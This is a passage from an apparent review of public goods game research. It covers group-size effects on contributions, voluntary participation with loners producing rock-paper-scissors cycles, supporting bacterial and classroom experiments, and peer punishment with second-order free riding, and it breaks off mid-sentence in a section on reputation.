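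Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton's 2015 study of small groups is harder to reconcile with the other results, and later authors disagree about what it found. According to Weimann and colleagues, it found a strong size effect on first-round contributions at a marginal return of 0.30 and no significant effect at 0.75. According to Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, it found no effect at low returns and a negative one at high returns. The two accounts may refer to different rounds. If the negative effect is real, larger groups can do worse than smaller ones even when the marginal return is fixed.

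### More people at the same interest rate

Far fewer researchers set out to hold r fixed, but several experiments contain such comparisons. Isaac and colleagues found that groups of 4 with a marginal return of 0.75 consistently contributed more than groups of 10 with a marginal return of 0.30, although r = 3 in both cases. Similarly, Isaac and Walker's main conclusion was that larger groups provided less of the public good when their marginal return was lower, which is the pattern Olson's argument implies.

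The effect of the net cost of contributing fades in large groups. In Isaac and colleagues' experiments, groups of 40 with a marginal per-capita return of 0.75 and groups of 100 with a return of 0.30 both had r = 30. Their contributions did not differ discernibly, even though the net cost of contributing rose from 0.25 to 0.70, the same increase as between the groups of 4 and 10.

Weimann and colleagues organised their analysis around the marginal return, but their data include four interest rates tested at more than one group size. The table sorts those results by interest rate, r, and gives contributions as a percentage of players' money.

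| r | Group size N | r/N | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 0.06 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| 1.2 | 30 | 0.04 | 26.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 0.02 | 26.3 | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 | 41.8 | 12.6 | 26.9 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 0.02 | 32.1 | 3.7 | 13.4 |
| 2.4 | 40 | 0.06 | 35.6 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| 2.4 | 60 | 0.04 | 35.6 | 7.5 | 20.2 |
| 3.6 | 30 | 0.12 | 37.4 | 14.8 | 25.6 |
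| 3.6 | 60 | 0.06 | 40.4 | 10.3 | 26.0 |

Average contributions at a given r barely change as the group grows from 20 to 60 players, but they halve as it grows from 8 to 100. The net cost of contributing may explain part of this difference. At r = 2, it rises from 0.75 in a group of 8 to 0.98 in a group of 100, but at r = 1.2 it is already 0.94 in a group of 20 and cannot rise much further.

Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, extended the comparison to 1,000 players. They kept r at 10, so the marginal return was 0.1 in a group of 100 and 0.01 in the group of 1,000. Participants made one decision a day for two weeks. Average contributions followed nearly the same course in both groups, rising slightly for the first few days and then declining slowly. There was only one group of each size, so chance could have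 affected the comparison, but random samples of 100 people from the large group behaved much like the smaller group.

Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from studies holding different quantities fixed. When r/N is fixed, larger groups usually contribute at least as much as smaller ones, but when r is fixed, contributions fall as a very small group grows and then level off. Nosenzo and colleagues reported a negative effect, which is the main exception.

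Barcelo and Capraro's second experiment kept the cost of contributing the same in small and large groups. It used the others-only game with an interest rate of 3, so a player could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents for the rest of the group. In pairs, the partner received all 30 cents, while in groups of eleven, each of the ten others received 3 cents. Full cooperation was worth the same to each player in both group sizes, yet cooperation fell from 41% in pairs to 26% in groups of eleven. With about 75 people in each condition, the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Barcelo and Capraro conclude that larger group size alone discourages cooperation, and that larger groups cooperate more only when they also have more to gain.

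### Goods with a ceiling

Many real goods stop improving once enough people contribute. For example, a hospital that needs fifty litres of blood doesn't benefit from one more. When the benefit is limited in this way, a growing group at first resembles the game with r/N fixed, because each contributor adds to everyone's income. Later it resembles the game with r fixed, because the total is limited.

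Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, therefore expected medium-sized groups to cooperate most. They assigned 1,195 online workers to groups of twelve different sizes, from 3 to 100. Each contributor gave up 10 cents and added 5 cents to every member's income, but contributors beyond the tenth added nothing. With each extra member, cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points up to a group size of 15, then fell by about 0.2 points. They chose 15 as the turning point after seeing that cooperation peaked there, which makes the two slopes look more certain than they are. A standard test for a curve, using a squared term for group size, was not significant.

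Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez tried to repeat the result and failed. They had the same people play in groups of eight different sizes, with ceilings of 10 or 20 contributors. Cooperation rose with group size without peaking, and the ceiling made no difference. In their main estimate, the odds of contributing were about 80% higher in a group of 40 than in a group of 5. They suggest that the peak at 15 in the earlier data may have been an outlier.

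Their own design has a weakness, however, because everyone played in the group of 40 first and in progressively smaller groups over the following months. If people became less generous with repetition, as they do in most public goods experiments, the data would look the same even if group size had no effect. Players received no feedback between sessions, which removes one reason for such a decline but not all of them. Nearly half of the participants in each treatment never contributed at any group size, and just under 10% always did.

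Wang and Zudenkova (2014) give a theoretical argument for a peak. They model groups that provide a public good repeatedly and whose members sometimes face temporary limits on what they can contribute. In their model, a larger group strengthens both the temptation to free-ride and a scale effect that favours cooperation. The scale effect is stronger in small groups, and the temptation is stronger in large ones. The one-round experiments cannot test this because the model depends on repeated play.

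### Confusion, conditional cooperation and concern for the group

Some contributions may be mistakes by people who do not realise that keeping their money pays best. Isaac and colleagues tested this by giving players a handout showing which choices would earn an individual, and the group, the most and the least. Contributions over ten rounds did not differ significantly from those of players without the handout. Barcelo and Capraro excluded anyone who could not say which choice would maximise their own gain, and the remaining players in groups of forty still gave 69%. Confusion about the basic incentive therefore cannot explain most of the giving in that experiment, or the effect of group size.

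Conditional cooperation, the willingness to contribute if others do, is a better explanation of the decline over rounds. When people see that the average is lower than their own contribution, they cut back, which lowers the average for everyone else. In the experiments by Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, about 37% of players made choices that correlated with the group average. But more than half showed no correlation with the average or with either of the two most common choices, so conditional cooperation describes a large minority of players at most.

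Contributions also depended on what players could see of each other's choices. In some of these 100-person groups, participants saw how many people had given each amount but not the average. By the sixth round, most were giving either everything or nothing. In these groups, 15–21% of players gave at least 80% of their money in every round, compared with 9% in the ordinary version. Seeing a group of players give everything seems to have encouraged others to do the same, although fewer players did so towards the end.

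In a game played once, players have no earlier contributions to react to, so conditional cooperation can explain why group size matters only if they expect more generosity from forty strangers than from four.

Concern for total welfare supplies a reason. Barcelo and Capraro consider a simple form of a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which a player puts weight α on their own income and 1 − α on the income of the whole group. Contributing costs the player (1 − r/N)c and raises the group's total by (r − 1)c, so the player contributes when

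α < N(r − 1) / (r(N − 1)).

With r/N = 0.5, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.67 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 40. In the larger group, everyone contributes except people who care almost exclusively about themselves. The same formula fits much of the evidence at a fixed interest rate. At r = 3, the threshold drops from 0.89 in a group of 4 to 0.74 in a group of 10. At r = 10, it is 0.91 in a group of 100 and 0.90 in a group of 1,000, so the model predicts almost no difference between these two sizes.

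Isaac and colleagues propose a measure that sounds quite different. They calculate how much the other players must give, as a share of one's own contribution, for a contributor to end up no worse off than if nobody had contributed. This share is

(N − r) / (r(N − 1)),

which is exactly 1 minus the threshold for α. At a marginal return of 0.30 it falls from 0.78 in a group of 4 to 0.26 in a group of 10 and 0.02 in a group of 100, so a contributor in the large group needs very little help to break even. Because the two expressions always move together, experiments that vary only r and N in the standard game cannot separate people who care about the group from people who hope that enough others will join in.

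Both accounts fail in Barcelo and Capraro's others-only game. The threshold for α there is 1 − 1/r, or 0.67, in both pairs and groups of eleven, yet cooperation was lower in the larger groups. Dislike of unequal outcomes could explain this. Someone who defects against a cooperating partner ends up 40 cents ahead, while a lone defector in a group of eleven ends up only 13 cents ahead of each of the others, so there is less inequality to feel bad about. In the standard game a defector's lead is c at every group size, so this motive predicts no group-size effect there. A model with both motives reproduces the direction of the effect in both of their experiments, but it has two adjustable parameters to fit four results.

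Capraro's alternative, the "cooperative equilibrium", has none. In it, players forecast how they would fare if everyone started out acting as a team and some were then tempted to leave. It also gets both directions right, but its predictions are too low. It predicts no contributions in the four-person game, where people gave 39%, and contributions of 35% in the forty-person game, where they gave 69%.

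Weimann and colleagues think people contribute more when the benefit of cooperating is easier to notice. As a proxy, they use the gap between the marginal return, r/N, and 1/N, the value above which cooperation benefits the group. A curve based on this gap fitted their data best in nine of twelve statistical comparisons. Groups of 20 with a marginal return of 0.06 and groups of 100 with 0.02 both have a gap of 0.01, and they contributed an average of 12% and 13%, respectively. The fit supports the gap as a predictor of contributions, but they did not measure what players noticed, and the gap also equals (r − 1)/N, the gain from full cooperation divided by the number of players.

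## What changes when players may stay out of the game?

In the compulsory game, every player drawn for a group must take part, and the only choice is whether to contribute. In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) credit Orbell and Dawes (1993) with the remark that most work on the prisoner's dilemma treats the players as if they were prisoners, although people can often walk away from a joint project. In the few experiments that had let people decline to play, the players as a whole were better off.

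The voluntary game adds loners, who stay out and receive a small payoff, σ, that does not depend on what others do. N players are still drawn at random from a large population, but any loners among them decline to play and earn σ each. The remaining S players take part and split the enlarged pool, so a defector earns r·c·n_C/S and a cooperator earns c less. If only one of the N is willing to join, no game takes place and that player also earns σ. Players choose their strategy before the draw and do not adjust it to the group they land in.

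The loner's payoff lies between 0 and (r − 1)c. Staying out is therefore better than joining a group of defectors, who earn nothing, but worse than joining a group of cooperators, who earn (r − 1)c each. From here on, c = 1.

With this addition, defectors no longer take over. If r is between 2 and N, all three strategies survive in a very large well-mixed population, and their shares rise and fall in turn.

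### Why the strategies form a cycle

Suppose N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, and consider two strategies at a time. Without loners, the game is compulsory, and defectors earn 0.4 more than cooperators on average. In a population of defectors and loners, the pool is always empty, so a defector with co-players earns 0 while a loner earns 1. In a population of cooperators and loners, a cooperator with co-players earns 2, and one without earns 1, the same as a loner. Defectors therefore replace cooperators, loners replace defectors and cooperators replace loners, as in rock-paper-scissors.

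Cooperators spread slowly at first. When they make up 1% of a population of loners, a cooperator meets another cooperator in only about 4% of games, so its average payoff is just 0.04 higher than a loner's. A rare defector in a population of cooperators has an advantage ten times as large. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) also notes that the population changes slowly when nearly everyone is a loner, and this affects the long-run averages.

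Cooperators can gain even when some of the few people who join are defectors, because loners make groups small. A contributor gets back r/S of each unit, where S is the number of participants. With r = 3, a member of a pair gets back 1.5 and so gains by contributing, whatever the partner does. The social dilemma exists only in groups with more than r participants.

Defectors still earn 1 more than the cooperators in their own group, so cooperators can spread only through Simpson's paradox, the effect that lets them win the compulsory game when r > N. Hauert and colleagues illustrate it with two groups of ten and r = 5. One group has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn 0, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Defectors earn more within each group, but cooperators average 2.4 overall and defectors 1.6, because most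 cooperators are in the group with the higher payoffs.

That example shows the arithmetic, but randomly formed groups of ten would rarely be so lopsided, and at r = 5 defectors would earn more on average. Random pairs at r = 3 better show how the paradox arises here. If half the participants cooperate, a cooperator earns 2 with a cooperating partner and 0.5 with a defecting one, which averages 1.25. A defector earns 1.5 or 0 with the same partners, which averages 0.75. The cooperators' lead of 0.5 equals their net gain from contributing, r/2 − 1.

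### How many loners it takes

A player who joins cannot know how large the group will be. Each of the other N − 1 invited players joins with probability 1 − z, where z is the share of loners in the population. In a group of S, contributing has a net cost of 1 − r/S. Averaging this cost over all possible group sizes gives the defectors' lead:

P_D − P_C = Σ (1 − r/S) · C(N − 1, S − 1) · (1 − z)^(S−1) · z^(N−S), for S from 2 to N.

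The sum starts at 2 because a lone volunteer earns σ whether or not he or she meant to pay. The probabilities for S from 1 to N add up to 1, so the "1" in the first bracket contributes 1 − z^(N−1). For the r/S part, the identity C(N − 1, S − 1)/S = C(N, S)/N produces another binomial sum, which comes to (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z) − r·z^(N−1). Subtracting the second part from the first gives

F(z) = P_D − P_C = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z).

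This formula doesn't include σ or the mix of cooperators and defectors, so which of these two groups does better depends only on how many people stay out. With no loners, F(0) is 1 − r/N, the net cost of contributing in the compulsory game.

For N = 5 and r = 3, F is zero at z ≈ 0.46. The table shows what a player who joins can expect at that point.

| Participants S | Probability | Net cost of contributing |
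|---|---|---|
| 1 (no game) | 5% | none |
| 2 | 21% | −0.50 |
| 3 | 37% | 0 |
| 4 | 29% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.40 |

The gain from contributing in pairs just offsets the losses in groups of four and five. Cooperators do better than defectors when there are more loners, because small groups become more common, and worse when there are fewer.

This balance is possible only if r > 2. The smallest game has two participants, so a contributor never gets back more than r/2 of a unit. If r ≤ 2, that is at most 1, and contributing does not pay in a group of any size. If r is between 2 and N, contributing pays in pairs but not in full groups. As loners become more common, the average net cost per game falls steadily from 1 − r/N towards 1 − r/2, so it crosses zero exactly once. (Hauert and colleagues prove this in their 2001 report from the curvature of (1 − z)F(z).)

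The threshold of 2 depends on the rule about lone volunteers. If a lone volunteer could run the project and keep the whole return, they would gain r − 1 by contributing, and cooperators could overtake defectors at any r above 1.

### Closed orbits

The shares x, y and z add up to 1, so two numbers describe the population. Hauert and colleagues use z and the share of cooperators among those willing to join, f = x/(x + y). The replicator equation then becomes

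df/dt = −f(1 − f)·F(z)

dz/dt = [σ − (r − 1)f] · z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)).

The first equation restates the group-size result that cooperators increase relative to defectors when F(z) is negative. The second compares joining with staying out. Participants earn (r − 1)f each on average when a game takes place, so loners spread when this is less than σ.

Both rates are zero when F(z) = 0 and f = σ/(r − 1). With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, loners make up about 46% of the population at this point, and cooperators and defectors each make up about 27%.

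Suppose the population starts with few loners and mostly cooperators. Defectors spread, and f falls. While f is above one half, joining yields more than staying out, so loners become even rarer. Once f drops below one half, loners increase. When they pass 46%, groups are small enough for cooperators to gain on defectors, and f recovers. Once f rises above one half, joining again yields more than staying out, so loners decline, groups grow, and defectors gain on cooperators again.

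These equations alone do not show whether the swings grow, shrink or repeat. To find out, Hauert and colleagues divide both rates by f(1 − f)z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)). This changes how fast the population moves but not the path it takes. The new rate for f depends only on z, and the new rate for z depends only on f:

df/dt = −g(z), where g(z) = F(z)/[z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))]

dz/dt = l(f), where l(f) = [σ − (r − 1)f]/[f(1 − f)].

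Let G be a function whose derivative is g, let L be one whose derivative is l, and let H = G(z) + L(f). As the population moves, H changes at the rate g(z)·l(f) − l(f)·g(z), which is zero. H therefore keeps its starting value for ever. (Physicists call such a system Hamiltonian. Energy plays the same role for a pendulum without friction.)

H has a single maximum, at the equilibrium mixture of the three strategies, and falls without limit towards the edges. Because H stays constant as the population changes, the population follows a contour line of H and returns to where it started. Every mixture of the three strategies except the equilibrium therefore lies on a closed loop. The population neither settles down nor loses a strategy, and the size of the swings depends on where it began.

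### The Red Queen result

Over a full cycle, all three strategies earn σ on average. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Each share returns to its starting value after one cycle, so this difference averages to zero. All three strategies therefore have the same average payoff, which is σ because loners always earn σ.

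The name "Red Queen" comes from Lewis Carroll's character, in whose country people must keep running to stay in the same place. Players keep changing strategy, but in the long run they earn σ, the same as if they had all stayed out of the game. That is still more than in the compulsory game, where income falls to zero.

The average of f over a cycle is σ/(r − 1) on every loop. Hauert and colleagues write in the 2002 paper that the average shares of the strategies also equal their equilibrium values, but numerical calculations in their 2001 report show that the average moves towards all loners on wider loops, probably because the population changes slowly near that state and spends a long time there. Only the ratio of cooperators to defectors is independent of the starting point.

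Raising the interest rate r lowers this ratio, σ/(r − 1), so a more productive project has a smaller share of cooperators among its participants. When each contribution produces more, it takes fewer contributors to make joining as good as staying out, and defectors fill the remaining places. The table gives the equilibrium for N = 5 and σ = 1.

| r | Loners | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators among participants |
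|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66% | 23% | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 32% | 27% | 41% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 53% | 33% |
| 4.5 | 10% | 26% | 64% | 29% |

As the interest rate r rises from 2.5 to 3, cooperators increase from 23% to 27% of the whole population. Hauert and colleagues' 2001 conclusion that raising the interest rate cannot increase cooperation therefore holds for the share of cooperators among participants, but not in the whole population. Above r = 3, a higher interest rate mostly replaces loners with defectors.

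Raising σ has the opposite effect on the ratio, increasing the cooperators' share among participants. The equilibrium share of loners does not change, because F does not contain σ. When staying out offers a higher payoff, people need a higher payoff to join, and only a larger share of cooperators can provide it.

Inviting more people raises the share of loners. At r = 3 and σ = 1, the share is 46% for groups of five, 76% for groups of ten and about 98% for groups of 100. In all three cases, a player who joins meets about 2.2 other participants on average, because the balance between cooperators and defectors requires groups of roughly that size. Inviting a large group therefore does not prevent cooperation, but most of those invited stay out.

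At r ≤ 2, defectors always gain on cooperators and no lasting mixture exists. The population stays close to all loners. If chance introduces enough cooperators, they spread briefly, defectors follow, and everyone returns to staying out. At r = N, every mixture of cooperators and defectors is in balance in the compulsory game, but when participation is voluntary, a few loners upset this balance. When they appear, a few groups fall below full size, and contributing brings a net gain in those groups. The loners then vanish, leaving more cooperators than before.

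### Other ways of learning

In 2001, Hauert and colleagues called the dynamics "highly degenerate", meaning that a small change to the equations would normally turn the closed loops into spirals. The long-run outcome could therefore depend on how people learn.

Under the best-reply rule, where players switch to the strategy that currently earns the most, the swings shrink and the population settles at the three-way mixture. Hauert and colleagues report in their 2004 survey that a population starting close to all defectors first moves to all loners and stays there until a random shock moves it away. Every strategy earns σ at the mixture, so players earn no more by responding in this more calculating way.

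Under "imitate the better", where players copy anyone who earns more, the outcome varies. In the 2002 paper, a simulation of 5,000 players with N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1 showed stable oscillations, which persisted when players made occasional mistakes and when σ, r and N varied at random. The 2004 survey finds closed loops for the same parameters but notes that with other values the population can move toward the mixture or away from it. Hauert (2005), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, says the swings may persist, die down, or grow until only one strategy is left. This qualifies the 2002 paper's description of the results as "extremely robust", because lasting coexistence is less certain even though the cycle of advantages survives these changes.

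Differences between players can help stabilise the mixture. Masuda (2008), in *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, divided a population into fast and slow learners, both of whom sometimes copied someone doing worse. In a symmetric rock-paper-scissors game where strategy frequencies would otherwise cycle in closed loops, any difference in learning speed made the swings die down. He proved this for the simpler game and used simulations to extend it to public goods games with loners. The swings shrink because slow learners do not all switch to the latest successful strategy at the same time as fast ones.

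### When contributors get nothing back

Cooperators recover in the voluntary game because in small groups they get back more than they contribute. De Silva, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism*, report that a well-meaning colleague called this a "sleight of hand". On this view, the model removes the social dilemma whenever cooperation has to increase, so it does not explain how people cooperate in one.

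The others-only variant tests the objection, since contributors there lose their whole payment at every group size. The defectors' lead becomes

P_D − P_C = 1 − z^(N−1),

which is the probability that a game takes place. It is positive whenever anyone is willing to join, so cooperators lose ground to defectors at every moment. The three-way equilibrium and the closed loops disappear. Sigmund and colleagues find the same pattern under the replicator equation, under "imitate the better" and under the curved imitation rule: every mixed population ends up close to all loners.

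The cycle of pairwise advantages is still there, because two cooperators who meet still earn more than two loners. Cooperation can therefore flare up, but only if the first people to join are almost all cooperators. The equation for dz/dt is the same as in the standard game, and combining it with the new lead shows that

[z/(1 − z)] · f^σ · (1 − f)^(r−1−σ)

stays constant. Take r = 3 and σ = 1, and suppose that 99% of the population are loners. If 90% of the rest are cooperators, the share of loners falls only to about 97% before it rises again. If 99.9% of the rest are cooperators, it falls to about 28%.

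The objection is therefore right about lasting coexistence in a very large population, which depends entirely on contributors getting part of their own payment back. It does not apply to the escape from mutual defection. Even in the others-only variant, defectors give way to loners, and income ends at σ instead of 0. (In a finite population, random switches of strategy keep setting off new bursts of cooperation, which becomes important once players can also punish.)

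An experiment with bacteria points to the same requirement. In *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity*, Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016) used *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose cells release a molecule called pyoverdine to collect iron. The cooperator strain produced pyoverdine, and the defector strain used it without producing any. The loner was a natural strain that makes a different, less efficient pyoverdine, which the other two cannot use. The benefit created by production was about five times what the cooperators lost by producing, which corresponds to an r of about 5.

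When the researchers grew only cooperators and defectors together in shaken cultures, defectors displaced the cooperators in 11 of 12 cultures within ten days, or about 50 generations. Some of these defectors were new mutants that had arisen among the cooperators. With the loner strain added, all three strains survived for the same ten days in all 12 cultures, and their shares shifted in the predicted order.

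In Inglis and colleagues' model of these bacteria, loners help only if cells share most of their pyoverdine with a few neighbours. Loners then take places that defectors could have occupied, and each producer gets a larger share of its own output. If the whole population shares the output, the producer's own share is negligible and the effect disappears. The researchers infer that something kept the molecules close to their producers even in the shaken cultures, perhaps the high density of cells, but they did not identify the mechanism. Their model does not require at least two participants, because a producer surrounded by loners keeps the full benefit. It therefore predicts cycles even when r is below 2, which confirms that the threshold in the standard game comes from the rule about lone volunteers.

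### Experiments with people

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the cycle on 280 first-semester biology students in twenty groups of 14. Semmann's thesis *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003) gives the full design. Each group played 57 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In each round a computer invited six of the 14. Each could take €1.25 as a loner or join the game, and those who joined then chose whether to pay €1.25 into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.6. In the model's terms, N = 6, r = 3.6 and σ = 1. When deciding whether to pay, players did not know how many others had joined.

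For the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented decisions in which one strategy was much more common than the others. Six groups saw mostly loners, eight saw mostly cooperators and six saw mostly defectors. In round eight, as the theory predicts, the students most often cooperated after seeing mostly loners, defected after seeing mostly cooperators, and stayed out after seeing mostly defectors.

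Players made real decisions in the remaining 50 rounds. When the most common strategy changed from one round to the next, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one (p < 0.001). The researchers also aligned the groups at the round in which a given strategy first peaked, and the other two strategies then rose in the expected order. Only that order counts as evidence, because a strategy must decline after its peak.

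These results are stronger evidence for the cycle of advantages than for the replicator equation, because students who saw the payoffs on a screen could work out the best response, and best responses produce the same order of strategies. The data also cannot show whether the swings were dying down. The shares averaged over all groups were almost constant in the last 30 rounds, at about 32% loners, 30% cooperators and 38% defectors, but the average would also be constant if the groups were still cycling and were at different points in their cycles.

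The theory predicts at least 42% loners, but students chose to stay out only 33% of the time. Among those who joined, 43% cooperated, compared with a predicted 38%. Every strategy should average €1.25 per round. Defectors earned significantly more, at €1.46, while cooperators earned €1.32, which was not significantly different from the prediction. Putting the observed shares into the payoff formulas gives about €1.48 for a defector and €1.33 for a cooperator, so the model describes the payoffs well. It is less accurate about how people respond to those payoffs, since more students kept joining than it predicts. Semmann describes the students as a little less averse to risk than expected.

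Semmann and colleagues also conclude that volunteering kept cooperation above the level usually seen after several rounds of a public goods game. But all twenty groups played the voluntary game, so the comparison relies on other experiments with different players and rules.

The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports a later experiment in which 90 students at Wenzhou University played repeatedly in groups of five. At r = 3, defectors were the most common type when σ was 0.5, and loners were the most common when σ was 1.5. In the well-mixed theory, the equilibrium share of loners is 46% in both cases, and a higher σ changes the balance between cooperators and defectors. The review treats the increase in loners as expected, but although the increase is intuitive, it does not follow from this theory. As in the German experiment, fewer people stayed out at the lower payoff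 than the theory predicts.

Some of the Wenzhou students still joined at r = 3 when σ was 2.5, although even full cooperation would have earned them only 2. The review suggests limited rationality and emotion as reasons. Raising r to 6 at the same σ moved choices towards cooperation. This does not contradict the prediction that a higher interest rate favours defectors, because with five players and r = 6 the game is no longer a social dilemma.

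*Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game* offers better support for the predicted effect of σ. In that experiment, the option to leave could reverse the usual decline in contributions if leaving paid enough. Pancotto, Righi and Takacs, in *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, found that loners avoided all forms of participation whenever they could, which fits the model's treatment of them as a separate type.

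Voluntary participation can also help through the threat to leave, which the model omits. In *The effect of voluntary participation on cooperation*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2017) had pairs of people play a public goods game once. Voluntary participation increased contributions, but only because players could threaten to leave a partner who did not contribute. Letting people choose whether to enter had no detectable benefit. A two-player game cannot become more favourable to contributors by shrinking, so the group-size mechanism did not cause this result. The model's loners cannot make such a threat, because they decide to stay out before they know who else has been invited.

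## Can punishment alone keep people contributing?

Fines make defecting less profitable, whereas loners only avoid defectors. In their 2004 survey, Hauert and colleagues add peer punishment to the compulsory game. In their basic model, it can sustain contributions in a large well-mixed population only for a time. Contributors who never punish earn at least as much as those who do, and once they have replaced enough of the punishers, defectors come back. People in laboratories punish more readily than the model predicts, and their fines usually raise contributions but do not always leave the group with more money.

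### Four strategies and a threshold

Punishment adds a second stage to the game. After everyone has chosen whether to contribute, each punisher fines every defector in the group. Each fine reduces the defector's payoff by β and the punisher's by γ. Contributing and punishing are separate choices, so there are four strategies.

| Strategy | Contributes | Punishes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
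| Punishing contributor | yes | yes | B − c(1 − r/N) − (N − 1)γy |
| Mild contributor | yes | no | B − c(1 − r/N) |
| Selfish defector | no | no | B − (N − 1)βp |
| Punishing defector | no | yes | B − (N − 1)βp − (N − 1)γy |

Here x is the share of players who contribute, y = 1 − x is the share who defect, and p is the share who punish, whether or not they contribute. A player with any of the four strategies receives B = r·c·(N − 1)x/N on average from other people's contributions. Of a player's N − 1 co-players, on average (N − 1)p punish and (N − 1)y defect. Defectors who punish fine others for defecting, a strategy Hauert and colleagues call paradoxical.

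Contributing has a net cost of c(1 − r/N), while defecting costs β(N − 1)p in fines. Contributors therefore earn more than defectors with the same habit of punishing when

p > (N − r)c / (βN(N − 1)).

This threshold is below 100% only if β(N − 1) > c(1 − r/N). If the fine is too small for this, a player earns more by defecting even if all co-players punish.

Hauert and colleagues use r = 1.5, c = 4 and β = 2. In groups of five, contributing has a net cost of 2.8, so an average of 1.4 of a defector's four co-players must be punishers to cancel the gain from defecting, a threshold of 35%. In groups of ten, the net cost rises to 3.4, but the required 1.7 punishers can come from nine co-players, so the threshold falls to about 19%.

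### Why larger groups need a smaller share of punishers

The gain from defecting never exceeds c, however large the group, but the total fine on a defector grows with every added punisher, because each one fines every defector in full. With c = 4 and β = 2, two punishers are enough to deter a defector in a group of any size, so a large group needs only a small share of punishers.

This advantage disappears if punishers in larger groups impose smaller fines. The last column of the table shows the threshold if β shrinks as the group grows, so that a defector whose co-players all punish always pays 8 in total.

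| Group size N | Net cost of contributing | Punishers needed among co-players | Threshold, β = 2 | Threshold, total fine of at most 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.80 | 1.40 of 4 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 3.40 | 1.70 of 9 | 19% | 43% |
| 20 | 3.70 | 1.85 of 19 | 10% | 46% |
| 100 | 3.94 | 1.97 of 99 | 2% | 49% |

Which column applies depends on whether a punisher can watch and fine ninety-nine people as effectively as four. Experiments offer little guidance because researchers have studied punishment mainly in small groups, as *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) points out.

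### How second-order free riders let defectors back in

A punishing contributor earns (N − 1)γy less than a mild contributor, who gets the same protection from defectors without punishing anyone. Mild contributors are second-order free riders because they give to the public good but leave others to impose the fines, which are a public good too. Sigmund and colleagues quote the game theorist Andrew Colman's remark that researchers had "replaced the problem of explaining cooperation with that of explaining altruistic punishment".

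The payoffs have a convenient property. If punishing is equally common among contributors and defectors at the start, it remains so, and the replicator equation splits into two simple parts:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[β(N − 1)p − c(1 − r/N)]

dp/dt = −p(1 − p)(N − 1)γy.

Contributors spread while p is above the threshold, but p falls as long as any defectors remain. A population with many defectors therefore needs well over 35% punishers at the start. If γ = 1 and half the players initially contribute, solving the two equations shows that about 75% must be punishers in groups of five, and about 60% in groups of ten. With fewer, p falls below the threshold while defectors remain, and the defectors take over.

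If the contributors take over the population, everyone earns (r − 1)c = 2, and nobody pays or imposes a fine. Punishing and mild contributors then do equally well, so selection no longer affects the share of punishers, which can rise or fall by chance.

Small outbreaks of defection can only lower the punishers' share of the population, because punishers give up some of their payoff to end them and mild contributors do not. In groups of five with 80% punishers, an outbreak in which 1% of the population defects dies out, but it lowers the punishers' share by about 0.2 percentage points. At 50% punishers, the same outbreak takes longer to die out and lowers their share by about 0.8 points. Once their share is below 35%, the next defectors earn more than the contributors and spread.

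Getting from defection back to punishment is much harder. In a population of selfish defectors, a lone punishing contributor loses 2.8 by contributing and another 4 by fining all four co-players. Those four lose 2 each, but most defectors are in other groups and lose nothing. Hauert and colleagues conclude that random shocks eventually bring the population to universal defection, where it stays. They note that standard theory predicts the same outcome for selfish players, and that this prediction conflicts with the evidence.

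Under some other learning rules, punishment does not succeed even temporarily. Hauert and colleagues left out the punishing defectors and tried "imitate the better" and best reply with the same parameters. Every population that started with a mixture of the other three strategies went directly to universal defection. Under the replicator equation, players abandon punishment more slowly as defectors become rare, because the cost of fining them shrinks. Under the other two rules, the size of the cost does not matter, so players keep abandoning punishment without slowing until it is too rare to deter anyone.

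Boyd and Richerson (1992) had already met this obstacle in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, where they examined cases in which punishers can gain at least as much as they lose by punishing. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), their analysis showed that punishers in such cases may increase at first but cannot exceed a modest share of the population, because contributors who do not punish can exploit them.

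The words "or anything else" in the title also apply to the public goods model, where fines can enforce a wasteful custom by the same mechanism as a useful one. The condition on β does not require r to be above 1. With r = 0.5, each contribution of 4 produces only 2 for the whole group, so everyone would be better off if nobody contributed. Yet in groups of five with β = 2, a player does better by contributing once 45% of players are punishers.

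### Reputation

The slow loss of punishers depends on their earning exactly the same as mild contributors when nobody defects. Hauert and colleagues break this tie by assuming that players occasionally learn their co-players' types, and that a contributor who knows none of them punishes withholds the contribution with a small probability μ.

This makes it costly to be known as mild. A mild player's co-player may find that the rest of the group is mild as well, and may then decide not to contribute. A single punisher in the group removes that temptation. When nobody defects for other reasons, the punishers' lead over mild contributors is

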